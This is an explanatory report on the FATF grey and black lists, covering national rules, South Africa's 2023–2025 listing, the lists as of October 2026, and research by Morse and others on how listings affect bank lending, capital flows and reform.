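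Countries have to turn these calls into national rules. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that firms in the United Kingdom must apply enhanced checks to all new and existing customers established in a blacklisted country. An individual is established in a country if they live there; being born there is not enough. A company is established there if it is incorporated or has its main place of business there. Firms must also apply the checks to relevant transactions in which either party is established in a blacklisted country, and ensure that their branches and subsidiaries there meet an equivalent standard.

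Until 30 June 2026, British firms had the same automatic duty to make enhanced checks for grey-listed countries. The duty now covers only blacklisted countries, but a firm must still make enhanced checks if it judges the risk to be high, and a customer's country can be one reason for that judgment. The change brought British law closer to what the FATF says a grey listing should mean.

A grey-listed country can move to the blacklist if its government withholds or abandons its political commitment, or if the country makes too little progress. About a year after the commitment, the review group starts to consider the country's overall record. It may find progress insufficient if the country has missed the deadlines for most of its actions or does not cooperate properly. The FATF can then call for enhanced due diligence and, if the country still fails to complete its plan, for countermeasures.

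Myanmar committed to an action plan in February 2020, and the plan's last deadline passed in September 2021. The FATF moved Myanmar from the grey list to the blacklist in October 2022 because most of the plan was still not done. It called for enhanced due diligence but has not called for countermeasures.

This step is not close to automatic, although the procedures read that way. The review group *may* find that progress is insufficient, and the Plenary can issue the public statement only by consensus. South Sudan has been on the grey list since June 2021 and is still there, even though the FATF said in June 2026 that all of the country's deadlines had expired and its progress was limited.

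### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

South Africa has gone through the whole process. The Plenary adopted the country's IMF-led evaluation in June 2021. The assessors rated it partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 of the 40 Recommendations. They rated three of the 11 outcomes low and the other eight moderate. The case predates the current thresholds, but these ratings would easily meet the first and third.

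South Africa used the following months mainly to change its laws. In December 2022 it enacted two large acts, one amending its laws on money laundering, companies, trusts and charities, and the other amending its terrorism law. The FATF acknowledged this and other progress, but put the country on the grey list at its February 2023 meeting (FATF, 2023). The laws were new, and South Africa had little evidence yet of how they worked.

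Its action plan contained 22 actions in eight groups:

1. Send more requests for legal help to other countries, to support investigations and confiscations.
2. Supervise lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses according to risk, and make every supervisor impose meaningful penalties.
3. Give authorities quick access to accurate information on beneficial owners, and punish companies that break the rules.
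4. Have the police and other investigators ask the financial intelligence unit for help more often.
5. Investigate and prosecute more cases of serious, complex money laundering and of all types of terrorist financing.
6. Find, seize and confiscate the proceeds of a wider range of crimes.
7. Update the assessment of terrorist-financing risks and base a national strategy on it.
8. Enforce financial sanctions against terrorists, and set up a working method of choosing whom to sanction at home.

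The seventh group mostly required research and drafting, and the government could do much of the third by creating a register, which it opened for companies in 2023. The fifth was the hardest because ministers cannot order a successful prosecution, especially if investigators lack experience or staff. By February 2025 the FATF considered 20 of the 22 actions complete or largely complete, and the remaining two concerned the investigation and prosecution of complex money laundering and terrorist financing.

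The FATF accepted South Africa's last two actions in June 2025, and a team visited the country at the end of July. On 24 October the Plenary removed South Africa from the list, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria. The FATF said all four had completed their plans within the agreed timeframes.

When it was removed, South Africa had spent 32 months on the grey list, and 52 months had passed since the Plenary adopted its evaluation. The removal is good evidence that the authorities were opening more cases, sharing more information and supervising more firms than in 2021, but much weaker evidence that money laundering had fallen, because almost everything in the plan was about what the authorities did.

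### The lists on 30 October 2026

The US Treasury's notice on the October changes mentions four removals and no additions, which leaves 18 countries on the grey list:

| Year of commitment | Countries still on the grey list |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Syria, Yemen |
| 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan |
| 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam |
| 2024 | Angola, Kenya, Lebanon, Venezuela |
| 2025 | Bolivia, Laos, Nepal, Virgin Islands (UK) |
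| 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea |

The blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

A country that manages to leave the grey list can reasonably expect to spend two to three years on it. Six countries left in 2026: Algeria after 20 months, Côte d'Ivoire after 24, Monaco and Namibia after 28, Bulgaria after 36 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after 48. Their median stay was 28 months, and South Africa's was close to that at 32.

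But these figures leave out the countries that get stuck on the list. Seven of the 18 now on it have been there longer than 28 months. Haiti and South Sudan have been listed for more than five years, and Syria and Yemen for more than 16. War or the collapse of public order explains some of these long stays, and more pressure from the FATF seems unlikely to shorten them.

Vietnam made its commitment to the FATF in June 2023, and all its deadlines had expired by the end of May 2025. In June 2026 the FATF still listed ten groups of unfinished actions, including work on crypto-asset regulation, beneficial ownership information, financial investigations, and gaps in the law on money laundering. It credited Vietnam with only "some steps" and "strongly" urged it to act swiftly. Cameroon and Haiti had also missed all their deadlines, but the FATF acknowledged their continued progress and encouraged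 them to go on.

In October, the FATF issued a further warning, this time to Vietnam over slow reform, according to the Reuters report *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). *Việt Nam vẫn bị giữ lại trong danh sách "xám FATF"* (2026), a commentary published by the Vietnamese opposition group Việt Tân, describes the FATF as significantly concerned about the country's progress. The commentator suspects that rules revealing who owns what would be awkward for people in power, but concedes that there is too little evidence to say anyone is deliberately obstructing them. A shortage of trained investigators and supervisors could also explain much of the delay.

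At the time of the October warning, Vietnam was 17 months past its final deadline, compared with 13 months for Myanmar when the FATF blacklisted it. Vietnam is a much larger trading economy, so enhanced checks on its customers would affect far more foreign banks and companies, which may make some delegations reluctant to agree to them. The Plenary's next regular meeting is in February 2027.

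## Why banks act on the list and whether governments then change their laws

Banks have reasons to react to a grey listing even though the FATF does not order them to. Supervisors can fine a bank heavily for handling criminal money, and a listing indicates where such money might come from. Some banks also have a legal duty to act on it. The political scientist Julia Morse calls the resulting pressure "unofficial market enforcement", and has produced the best-known evidence that it makes governments change their laws. There is fairly strong evidence that laws change after a listing, but it is much less clear that banks cause the change, because later researchers could not find the general fall in lending that her explanation relies on.

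### How a foreign bank decides

Suppose a large bank in London holds an account for a small bank abroad, which uses it to send and receive payments for its own customers. The FATF then puts the small bank's country on the grey list.

The London bank gives every country a risk score based on factors such as corruption, sanctions and the quality of regulation. A listing raises that score. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for firms, recommends including FATF listings in these scores. It also recommends reading the evaluation behind each listing, because listed countries are not equally risky. A bank that doesn't read the evaluations will treat Kuwait and Iraq alike.

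An account with a higher score needs closer checks. Staff ask more questions about who owns the small bank and who its customers are, and they hold more payments for review. The customers at both ends notice the delay.

The bank also has to consider the consequences of missing a criminal payment. Morse (2019), in *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade*, uses the US government's $1.9 billion fine against HSBC in 2012 to explain why banks have cut back on business in poor countries. If a payment through the account turns out to be criminal, the listing makes the mistake harder to excuse, because a supervisor may well ask why the bank kept serving a country on a public list of problem cases.

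Finally, the bank compares these costs with what the account earns. The numbers below are invented, in thousands of dollars a year. They are based on a fine of $50 million and a listing that raises the yearly chance of one from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

| | Small market, before listing | Small market, after | Large market, before listing | Large market, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
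| Ordinary running costs | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Checks on customers and payments | 100 | 180 | 300 | 540 |
| Expected cost of fines | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Profit or loss | 50 | −80 | 1,650 | 1,360 |

The bank now loses money in the small market. It would have to raise its fees by 20 percent to break even, and might prefer to close the account. In the large market it earns less but has no reason to leave. The same listing can therefore cut off a country with a small market but only inconvenience one with a large market.

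The example also assumes that the listing gave the bank new information. If the bank had already scored the small country as high-risk, it was already paying for the extra checks, and the listing might change nothing. So the grey list should have the most effect on small markets that banks had previously thought fairly safe.

### Laws that refer to the list

Banks in the EU have less choice, because a 2015 directive, amended in 2018, requires them to apply enhanced checks to business involving countries on the European Commission's list of "high-risk third countries".

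The European Commission makes its own list, but since 2020 it has started from the FATF's lists, so the EU normally lists the same countries. A grey listing therefore usually creates a legal duty in the EU that the FATF says it does not call for. In 2019 the Commission tried to be more independent, with a list that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, but the member states unanimously rejected it. A new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows narrower measures for countries with lesser weaknesses.

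"Third countries" means countries outside the EU, so the rule never covered Bulgaria, although it was on the grey list for three years. FinCEN notified American banks of that listing, and ABA Banking Journal's *International task force updates lists of countries with AML deficiencies* (2023) passed the notice on to the industry the same day. A Bulgarian company could therefore face more questions from a bank in New York than from one in Frankfurt.

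National rules vary too. Britain stopped requiring automatic enhanced checks for grey-listed countries in June 2026, while EU banks still have a legal duty to check. If British banks go on treating these countries as they did before, the legal duty probably had little effect on their behaviour. If they relax their checks, a good part of what looks like market enforcement was ordinary regulation by a few rich governments.

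### Morse's evidence on terrorist-financing laws

Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (*International Organization*, 2019) that a public rating can move markets when investors regard the organisation behind it as a credible judge and the rated countries compete for those investors' money. Banks know they should treat risky countries differently but have no agreed way to measure the risk, and the FATF gives them a simple measure that they can put straight into a model. Morse developed the theory in a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021).

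Morse argues that because banks in a listed country face delays and higher costs when they deal with foreign banks, they ask their own government for stricter regulation, which banks don't usually do. In a 2023 talk on the book, Morse said that bankers' associations are often the ones who warn the government, since senior politicians may never have heard of the FATF. In the Philippines, firms that send overseas workers' money home also pushed for reform. To keep their foreign partners, some banks in emerging economies adopted stricter checks than local law required.

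To test the effect on governments, Morse looked at laws against terrorist financing. They suit the test because a country either has an adequate law or does not, and because fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. The UN Security Council ordered all states to do so after the attacks of 11 September, but many of the resulting laws had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had what Morse counts as a strong law. The FATF issued the first of its current lists in February 2010. By 2015 more than 100 countries had a strong law.

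Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had adopted such laws, while an unlisted country had about a 25 percent probability of having done so. She also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt them. These figures are consistent if "eight times" refers to the chance of adoption in any given month. A steady monthly chance that gives a 25 percent probability over five years would give about 90 percent if it were eight times as high.

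Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than several listed countries. Germany is rich and had enough lawyers to draft such laws, so a shortage of expertise can't fully explain why countries had weak laws.

### Whether they would have reformed anyway

The FATF does not choose countries at random, so comparing listed countries with unlisted ones requires some care. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed, so the listed countries had the most obvious gaps in their laws. Most had also made the political commitment that goes with a grey listing. A government willing to promise a new law is more likely to pass one, with or without pressure from banks.

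Other features of the process, by contrast, tend to make the measured effect of listing smaller. Countries that were about to reform can use the time before a listing to avoid it, so those that are listed should be the slower reformers. Some unlisted governments also reform because they fear a listing, which makes the unlisted group look better.

Chance or prior intention is very unlikely to explain why nearly all of the worst performers passed strong laws within five years while three-quarters of the others did not. Listing probably sped up legislation a lot. But along with any pressure from banks, listing brings an action plan, repeated meetings with foreign officials and often technical help. A plan that makes a terrorist-financing law a condition of removal should produce such laws even if banks ignore the listing. Morse's comparison measures the combined effect of all these things.

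She has two reasons for giving banks much of the credit. One is that the countries quickest to comply were those for which cross-border banking mattered most. Her theory predicts this, but it would also happen if those governments merely expected banks to punish them.

Morse also found that lending fell. Using quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements for 2010 to 2015, she estimated how a country's liabilities to foreign banks changed when the FATF listed it, controlling for fixed differences between countries, trends over time and economic conditions such as inflation and debt. The coefficient on listing was −0.157 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a fall of 14.5 percent, although people usually read it as 15 to 16 percent.

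Individual cases are less clear. Lending to the Philippines did not change much after the grey listing and dropped sharply only later, when the country faced a more serious listing. Lending to Turkey also fell, but Turkey is an FATF member and the FATF was also threatening to suspend it. In both countries, the large reaction by banks or the government came with a threat beyond an ordinary grey listing.

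Morse's working paper on trade extends the argument to exports. Exporters often want a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once the goods arrive as agreed, and this requires banks in the two countries to deal with each other. If the banks stop doing so, exports should fall most where sellers and buyers cannot rely on the courts. Morse found a fall only in listed countries with high contract risk, which supports her mechanism. The size of the fall is harder to believe, and the paper gives it as 40.9 percent in the abstract but 53 percent in the introduction. Countries with weak courts also tend to have other problems that reduce exports, and a list that requires no sanctions seems unlikely to cut a country's exports in half.

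### Whether banks react as the theory requires

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, re-ran Morse's analysis of bank lending and got a different result. Morse's model dropped every observation with missing economic data, which left only 10 of the 47 listed countries and 656 quarterly observations.

To check the result, they first removed the economic variables but kept the same 656 observations, and the estimate barely changed, from −0.157 to −0.148. Leaving out the variables also let them bring back the countries that had dropped out, which raised the number of observations to 2,680. With these countries included, the estimated effect shrank to −0.029, equivalent to a fall of less than 3 percent, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

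This seriously weakens the 15 to 16 percent figure as an estimate for listed countries in general. The ten countries have unusually complete statistics and are not a random sample. Foreign banks may follow these countries most closely, so the fall could be real but limited to them.

Case-Ruchala and Nance also tried a newer method designed for countries entering a list at different times. With quarterly data, the central estimate was a fall of about 9 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent. Morse's figure is well within that range, so they did not find an effect, but they did not show that there is none. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, and work at the IMF look for the same compliance response in cross-border financial flows.

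To understand why banks might ignore a listing, Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed compliance experts and companies that sell customer data to banks. The interviewees described the FATF's lists as one of a great many inputs and said their systems did not give the lists especially heavy weight. Banks can buy profiles of millions of people and companies, updated daily, and a bank that knows who a customer is has less reason to rely on whether the customer's country is listed.

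The researchers conducted only seven interviews, several of them with firms that sell an alternative to crude country lists, which is reason for some scepticism. But they also checked a questionnaire that the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, wrote for vetting other banks. Nine of its 107 numbered questions mention the FATF, and none mentions its lists. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the lists are public and a bank doesn't need to ask a customer whether its country is on one.

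Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025), in *Banking Bad?*, tested what banks do more directly by setting up a dozen companies around the world and using them to approach banks, varying the risk and the potential reward. The banks responded only slightly to country risk and little to the prospect of more revenue. The first result fits poorly with Morse's theory, and the second with the invented example above, in which profit decides everything. However, opening an account for an unknown company is a different decision from keeping a long-standing link with a foreign bank, and Morse expects most of the damage to come from the second.

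Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that the lists work through a "rational myth" in which governments reform to avoid a listing because they believe it will hurt their economies, even though the average harm is too small to detect. If so, Morse could be right that listing leads governments to change their laws but wrong that it reduces bank lending. The system would also be more fragile than it looks, since governments that learned of this evidence might stop worrying about being listed.

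That would be risky, because the average effect could be near zero even if a few small countries suffered a disaster, and no minister knows in advance whether theirs will be one of them.

### Other explanations for the spread of the rules

Researchers who study "policy diffusion", the spread of similar policies from one country to another, had offered explanations for these laws before Morse. J. C. Sharman argued in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) that developing countries adopted anti-laundering rules because of direct coercion, imitation, and competition for a good reputation, rather than because they had studied the rules and found that they worked.

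Coercion is the easiest mechanism to see. Sharman quoted an official who said that the prospect of a blacklisting concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Powerful states can add their own threats. Nauru gave in after the FATF put it on the first list, but the United States had also taken separate measures against it, so the case is poor evidence that a list works alone.

Under imitation, a government adopts the rules because respectable countries have them. It may copy a foreign law without having much of a laundering problem, much as a new state sets up a central bank. Competition for reputation is closer to Morse's theory because it also involves the fear of losing business. A small financial centre wants to look at least as clean as its rivals, since investors can easily go to one of them instead, but it is responding to what those rivals do rather than to a listing.

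Aid and technical help can also lead governments to change their laws. In a working paper on development agencies, Williams (2008) found very little evidence that money laundering holds back growth in poor countries, which was the agencies' stated reason for promoting these rules. He argued that Western states were using the agencies to draw developing countries into the system. The United States also ran training events across Latin America in the 1990s and 2000s. A ministry may not need a threat from banks to act if foreign experts help it draft the bill and donors want the bill passed.

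The timing fits Morse's explanation better than imitation or learning. After 2001 governments had a UN order, plenty of political will and a clear example to copy, but only about 20 had strong laws eight years later. The number rose sharply once the FATF began naming countries. But from 2008 the G20, a group of large economies, was also pressing for tougher financial standards, so pressure from powerful states increased at about the same time as the listing began.

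US fines and the importance of the dollar clearly give the system much of its force, but the US government does not seem to control the results for individual countries. Zerden (2022), who reviewed Morse's book for Lawfare, noted that at least 18 US allies had been on the list. One would expect Washington to protect its friends if the list were simply a tool of American foreign policy.

More than one of these explanations can be true. After a country is listed, its banking association is alarmed, donors have a reason to send help and the justice ministry knows which law to copy. For a single country, good interviews might show which of these came first. Across many countries, researchers could compare those that narrowly met a threshold for review with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be similar in other respects. That comparison would isolate the effect of the FATF's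 process as a whole, but not how much of the effect comes from banks.

### Passing a law and applying it

A terrorist-financing law is among the easiest changes for the FATF to secure. It is easy to pass, few people will publicly oppose it, and the government can show it to assessors the next day. Duties that require daily work from private firms are harder to secure. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states were compliant or largely compliant with the requirement to criminalize money laundering, while laws on customer checks remained a major weakness. Such checks can fail badly even in a rich country with experienced supervisors. A leak from HSBC's Swiss business showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

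In her talk, Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks. She did not call this relationship causal, because a government worried about terrorism will be taking many other measures against it at the same time.

Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from doctoral research that used Morse's listing data, extended to 2018. The research tested whether each country's terrorist attacks, deaths and injuries were related to its having been listed by the FATF three years earlier, a gap that allows time for reforms to take effect. Terrorism was still increasing in listed countries after those three years, and the result was statistically significant in seven of eight models. However, some countries, such as Yemen and Syria, were at war while they were on the list, and financing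 laws could not have ended those wars. The finding is therefore weak evidence that listing fails, but it does not support the idea that almost 100 percent adoption of strong laws made the listed countries safer.

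## Evidence from capital flows

Bank lending is only one way foreign money reaches a country. A foreign carmaker may build a factory there, a pension fund may buy its government's bonds, and a supplier may give a local importer three months to pay. If market enforcement works, a grey listing should reduce these flows too.

Two studies have tested whether grey-listing reduces capital inflows. Both found that it does, but their estimates differ widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimated a fall of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (April 2026), by Guillermo Lagarda and Paulina Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated 1.3 to 2.6 percent. The smaller figures are easier to believe, though they also have problems.

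Economists sort capital flows into three types. Foreign direct investment gives the investor a lasting stake in a business, such as a factory. Portfolio investment is buying shares and bonds without gaining control of the issuer. "Other investment" is mostly loans, deposits and trade credit. Inflows are what foreigners put into a country less what they take back out, and outflows are what residents put into assets abroad.

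### The pattern around a listing

Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. They left out China, partly because of its size, and removed extreme values. They measured each flow as a share of the country's GDP in that quarter. They also counted the "non-cooperative" listings of the early 2000s as grey listings, although those countries had not agreed to an action plan.

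They began by comparing each country's flows around a listing with its average in ordinary quarters, meaning those outside the global financial crisis and not close to a listing. The comparison covered the year before the listing, the quarter of the listing and the year after.

In the quarter of the listing, capital inflows were below normal by more than 6 percent of GDP, but they then recovered quickly. Kida and Paetzold suggest that foreign investors overreact at first because they don't know how local firms will cope or what other investors will do. They then correct themselves as they learn more.

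Outflows from residents, by contrast, rose a few quarters before the listing, then fell below their usual level by about 3 percent of GDP when it came. Residents generally know more about their country than foreigners do, so they may have expected the listing. They may also have been reacting to a problem unrelated to the FATF.

Some of the missing inflow could have gone through informal channels. A country's balance of payments includes an entry for "net errors and omissions", which picks up money that statisticians cannot trace. This entry rose slightly around listings, but far too little to explain the fall in recorded inflows.

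### Choosing among 2,842 controls

A simple comparison of capital flows cannot separate the effect of grey-listing from other influences. Higher US interest rates draw money out of emerging economies, and a country that is running out of foreign reserves will lose investors whatever the FATF does. Researchers usually control for such factors in regressions.

Kida and Paetzold started with 15 domestic variables, such as exchange rates, reserves and credit ratings, and 22 international ones, such as US interest rates and the VIX, which measures how much investors expect US share prices to swing. Adding squares, changes over time and combinations of these gave them 2,842 candidate variables. That is too many to include with only a few thousand observations, and picking a handful by judgment would let a researcher reach almost any answer.

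They used lasso, a form of regression that charges a price for complexity. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. Lasso chooses the ones that minimise

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Here y is the capital flow, x is the set of candidate controls, β is the vector of their coefficients, and λ is the penalty on the size of those coefficients. Lasso sets a variable's coefficient to zero when the variable improves the fit too little to offset the penalty.

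Lasso was designed for prediction, so on its own it can give a misleading estimate of cause and effect. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a version called double selection, which has three steps:

1. Use lasso to find the controls that predict capital inflows, leaving the listing out.
2. Use lasso to find the controls that predict the listing.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on the listing, including every control that either lasso picked.

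The regression in the last step is

yᵢₜ = β₀dᵢₜ + wᵢₜ′β + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

for country i in quarter t. The variable d is 1 around a listing and 0 otherwise, w is the set of selected controls, μ is the country's usual level of inflows and ε is the error. Kida and Paetzold also allowed each year its own average. The number they wanted is β₀, the change in inflows that goes with a listing.

A country's credit rating might be only a modest predictor of inflows but a strong predictor of listing. Lasso might then drop the rating when predicting inflows, and the estimated effect of listing would include damage done by poor credit. Using lasso to predict listing as well would restore the rating as a control.

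### The IMF result

In the main estimate, the indicator for listing, d, equals 1 for seven quarters, from three quarters before the FATF's announcement to three quarters after it. Missing data reduced the sample to 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had listed.

| Type of inflow | Fall, percent of quarterly GDP | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All inflows | 7.6 | 4.6 to 10.5 |
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
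| Portfolio investment | 2.9 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Other investment | 3.6 | 2.2 to 4.9 |
| *of which* banks | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| *of which* other private | 2.4 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| *of which* official | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.7 |

The three main types add up to 9.5, not 7.6, probably because each regression has its own sample and controls. Private money fell by much more than official money, as expected if the pressure comes from markets. But banks account for only a modest part of the fall. If these figures are right, a theory of market enforcement limited to foreign banks, as Morse's estimate of bank lending is, leaves out most of the reaction.

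The interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent describes the uncertainty about the average decline, so it does not support Kida and Paetzold's claim that most countries' declines fall within it. Individual countries could do far better or far worse.

The size of the estimate depends on how many quarters around the listing they counted:

| Quarters counted | Fall in all inflows, percent of quarterly GDP |
|---|---|
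| 3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 8.2 |

The average fall gets larger as quarters further from the listing are added, which is odd, because it should get smaller if a listing causes a sharp fall followed by a recovery. In the simple comparison, the seven-quarter average is even worse than the fall in the listing quarter itself. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that other influences may inflate the estimates for longer periods, but also point out that some investors react early or late. The steady rise makes it likely that many of these countries were going through a bad couple of years anyway.

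### From quarterly GDP to dollars

In an economy with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or about $25 billion a quarter, a fall in inflows of 7.6 percent of GDP is $1.9 billion a quarter. If inflows stay that much lower for all seven quarters, the total reduction is $13.3 billion. The 95 percent interval is about $1.15 billion to $2.63 billion for one quarter and about $8 billion to $18.4 billion for the whole period.

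A fall in capital inflows is not itself a loss of GDP. If a foreign fund decides not to buy $100 million of a country's bonds, the country has $100 million less to spend but also owes $100 million less. This reduces output only if the borrower had a good use for the money and can't raise it elsewhere.

The 7.6 figure is now the standard number in news coverage of the grey list, but journalists often mistake it for a percentage of annual GDP. The mistake is easy to make because Kida and Paetzold give no number in their abstract, write only "percent of GDP" in their results section, and specify that the GDP is quarterly only in their description of the data.

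Business Daily's *What Kenya stands to lose in financial crimes grey list* correctly applies the 7.6 percent figure to capital inflows but leaves out "quarterly". A reader could easily conclude that a $100 billion economy loses $7.6 billion at once, four times the estimate for a quarter. (Four quarters at the same rate would total $7.6 billion, so the omission is harmless for readers who know the figure is a rate.) Mwanaspoti's *Why Kenya has to wriggle out of ‘grey list’ sooner than later* makes a worse mistake by presenting 7.6 percent of GDP as the effect "on the economy", as though output would shrink by that much. In New Business Age's *Experts warn of decline in investment after Nepal’s grey listing*, an expert cites the IMF for a possible fall of over 7 percent in Nepal's "capital investment", which is a different quantity.

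A summary by the law firm White & Case also contains an error. It gives the total decline as a share of GDP but then says foreign direct investment fell by "3%", omitting "of GDP". Suppose our $100 billion economy normally receives direct investment worth 4 percent of GDP, or $1 billion a quarter. A fall of 3 percent of GDP would reduce that by $750 million a quarter, while a 3 percent fall would reduce it by only $30 million.

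The Shift News' *Malta's foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* correctly converts 7.6 percent of GDP into about €247 million, using Malta's GDP for one quarter, €3,251.8 million. But it wrongly says that the FATF listed 78 of the 81 countries in the sample. The correct number is 28, and the FATF listed 78 countries worldwide over the period.

### The Inter-American Development Bank's estimate

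Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed. Their capital-flow series runs to 2024, so it includes many listings that came too late for the IMF paper. They also looked at payments between banks, using records of interbank messages from 2010 to 2017, and at foreign-exchange transactions.

Lagarda and Verastegui repeated the double-selection lasso and then tried a more flexible method, double debiased machine learning, using random forests. These average the predictions of many decision trees and can capture nonlinear relationships. From the same controls, one forest predicts each country's inflows and another predicts whether the country is close to a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui subtracted these predictions from the actual values and compared the two sets of differences. If inflows fall short of the prediction when a country is listed despite a low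 predicted chance of listing, the listing is a plausible cause. To limit overfitting, they trained the forests on four-fifths of the countries, made predictions for the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had covered every country.

The table shows changes as a percentage of quarterly GDP. The last column gives the sudden change at the listing date, which comes from a separate method.

| Flow | Lasso | Random forests | Jump at the listing date |
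|---|---|---|---|
| Capital inflows | −2.6 | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| Bank inflows | −2.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Foreign-exchange inflows | −0.5 | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.2 |
| Capital outflows | +1.9 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

For the $100 billion economy, a fall in capital inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of GDP amounts to $325 million to $650 million each quarter. This is much less than $1.9 billion, but still large enough to matter to a finance minister.

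The largest of these estimates is weakly supported. Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall in capital inflows of only 0.4 percent, indistinguishable from zero, when they used no controls and had 12,846 observations. The fall reached 2.6 percent when they added all the controls, but missing data had then cut the sample to 847. Case-Ruchala and Nance found the same kind of problem in Morse's work on bank lending.

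The random forests estimate a fall of 2.3 percent using all 12,846 observations, which is somewhat reassuring. However, 86 countries yield at most 8,600 observations over the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, so that sample must include countries missing from the description.

The margins of error also look too small. The standard error fell from about 1.6 to 0.5 as the lasso sample shrank by 93 percent, although a smaller sample would normally increase it. This could happen if the remaining countries had much steadier flows, but nothing in the paper indicates that they did. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent across methods and data, but its size is less certain than an estimate with two decimal places implies.

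### The jump at the listing date

The method behind the last column is regression discontinuity in time, which relies on the FATF publishing its list on a particular day. If capital flows would otherwise have moved smoothly, a sudden break at that date is probably the effect of publication.

Lagarda and Verastegui used data from the four quarters before each listing, the listing quarter and the four quarters after it. They fitted one straight line to the quarters before the listing and another to the quarters from the listing onwards, giving most weight to the quarters closest to the listing. Their estimate of the listing's effect is the gap between the two lines at the listing. Because the method compares each country with itself, lasting differences between countries can't distort the result, and neither can slow trends.

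They expected a break because many banks sort countries by risk with automated systems, which they typically update when the FATF publishes its statement. An analyst may worry about a country earlier, but the software starts sending the country's payments for manual checks after the update.

The method suits daily data much better than quarterly data. Diebold (2017) explains that researchers with frequent data, such as asset prices, can use a narrow window around an event and credibly attribute a break to it. With macroeconomic data they often need a wide window, so they have to model everything else that happens inside it. Nine quarters is more than two years, long enough for an election, a drought and a change of central-bank governor. With only four points on one side of the event and five on the other, a single unusual quarter can also tilt a fitted line and create a gap.

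Quarterly data also make the timing of a listing imprecise. If the FATF lists a country in late June, the method counts April to June as the first quarter after the listing, although nearly all of that quarter came before the announcement. The main estimate for capital inflows uses only 34 listing dates, and the one for bank payments uses only 14.

Lagarda and Verastegui ran several checks. When they replaced the true listing dates with the dates of other FATF statements, the jumps almost disappeared. They repeated this at random 500 times for each type of inflow, and the real estimate was far outside the usual range of the results. Oil prices, US interest rates and the VIX showed no jump at listing dates. When they left out countries that the FATF had listed more than once, capital inflows still fell by 1.3 percent and bank inflows by 1.0 percent. These checks make it unlikely that the season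 or the FATF's calendar produced the result, but they cannot rule out problems in the listed countries that happened to peak in the same quarter.

The outflow results are less reliable. Lagarda and Verastegui write that bank outflows rose by about 0.6 percent of GDP at the listing date, but their tables show a fall of 0.67 percent.

### What comes back after removal

When the FATF removes a country from the grey list, inflows recover only part of what they lost. Bank inflows rise by about 0.76 percent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by about 0.86 percent, each roughly 60 percent of the drop at listing. The recovery ranges from 40 to 70 percent across different versions of the estimate. The bank figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.65 in the main results, although the paper marks it as statistically significant.

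Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the incomplete recovery to the cost of rebuilding relationships between banks. A bank that has closed a foreign bank's account must repeat all its checks to reopen it, and may decide that a small market does not justify the work. Their payment records fit this explanation, since the number of counterparties sending money to a country fell when it was listed, stayed low for several quarters and rose only gradually around the time it was removed.

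The estimate covers only the jump in inflows at removal, so it does not show that 30 to 60 percent of the lost inflow never returns. Inflows may already have recovered during the years on the list, as the V shape in the IMF data suggests. Investors also get advance notice of removal when the FATF initially finds that a country has substantially completed its plan, and any money that returns then would make the later jump smaller.

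### Which countries lose most

Lagarda and Verastegui split the countries by income and by how open they were before listing. These are the random-forest estimates, as a percentage of quarterly GDP:

| Group | Bank inflows | Capital inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing economies | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| Advanced economies | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| More open to trade | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Less open to trade | −1.5 | −2.1 |
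| More open to foreign capital | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Less open to foreign capital | −1.4 | −1.9 |

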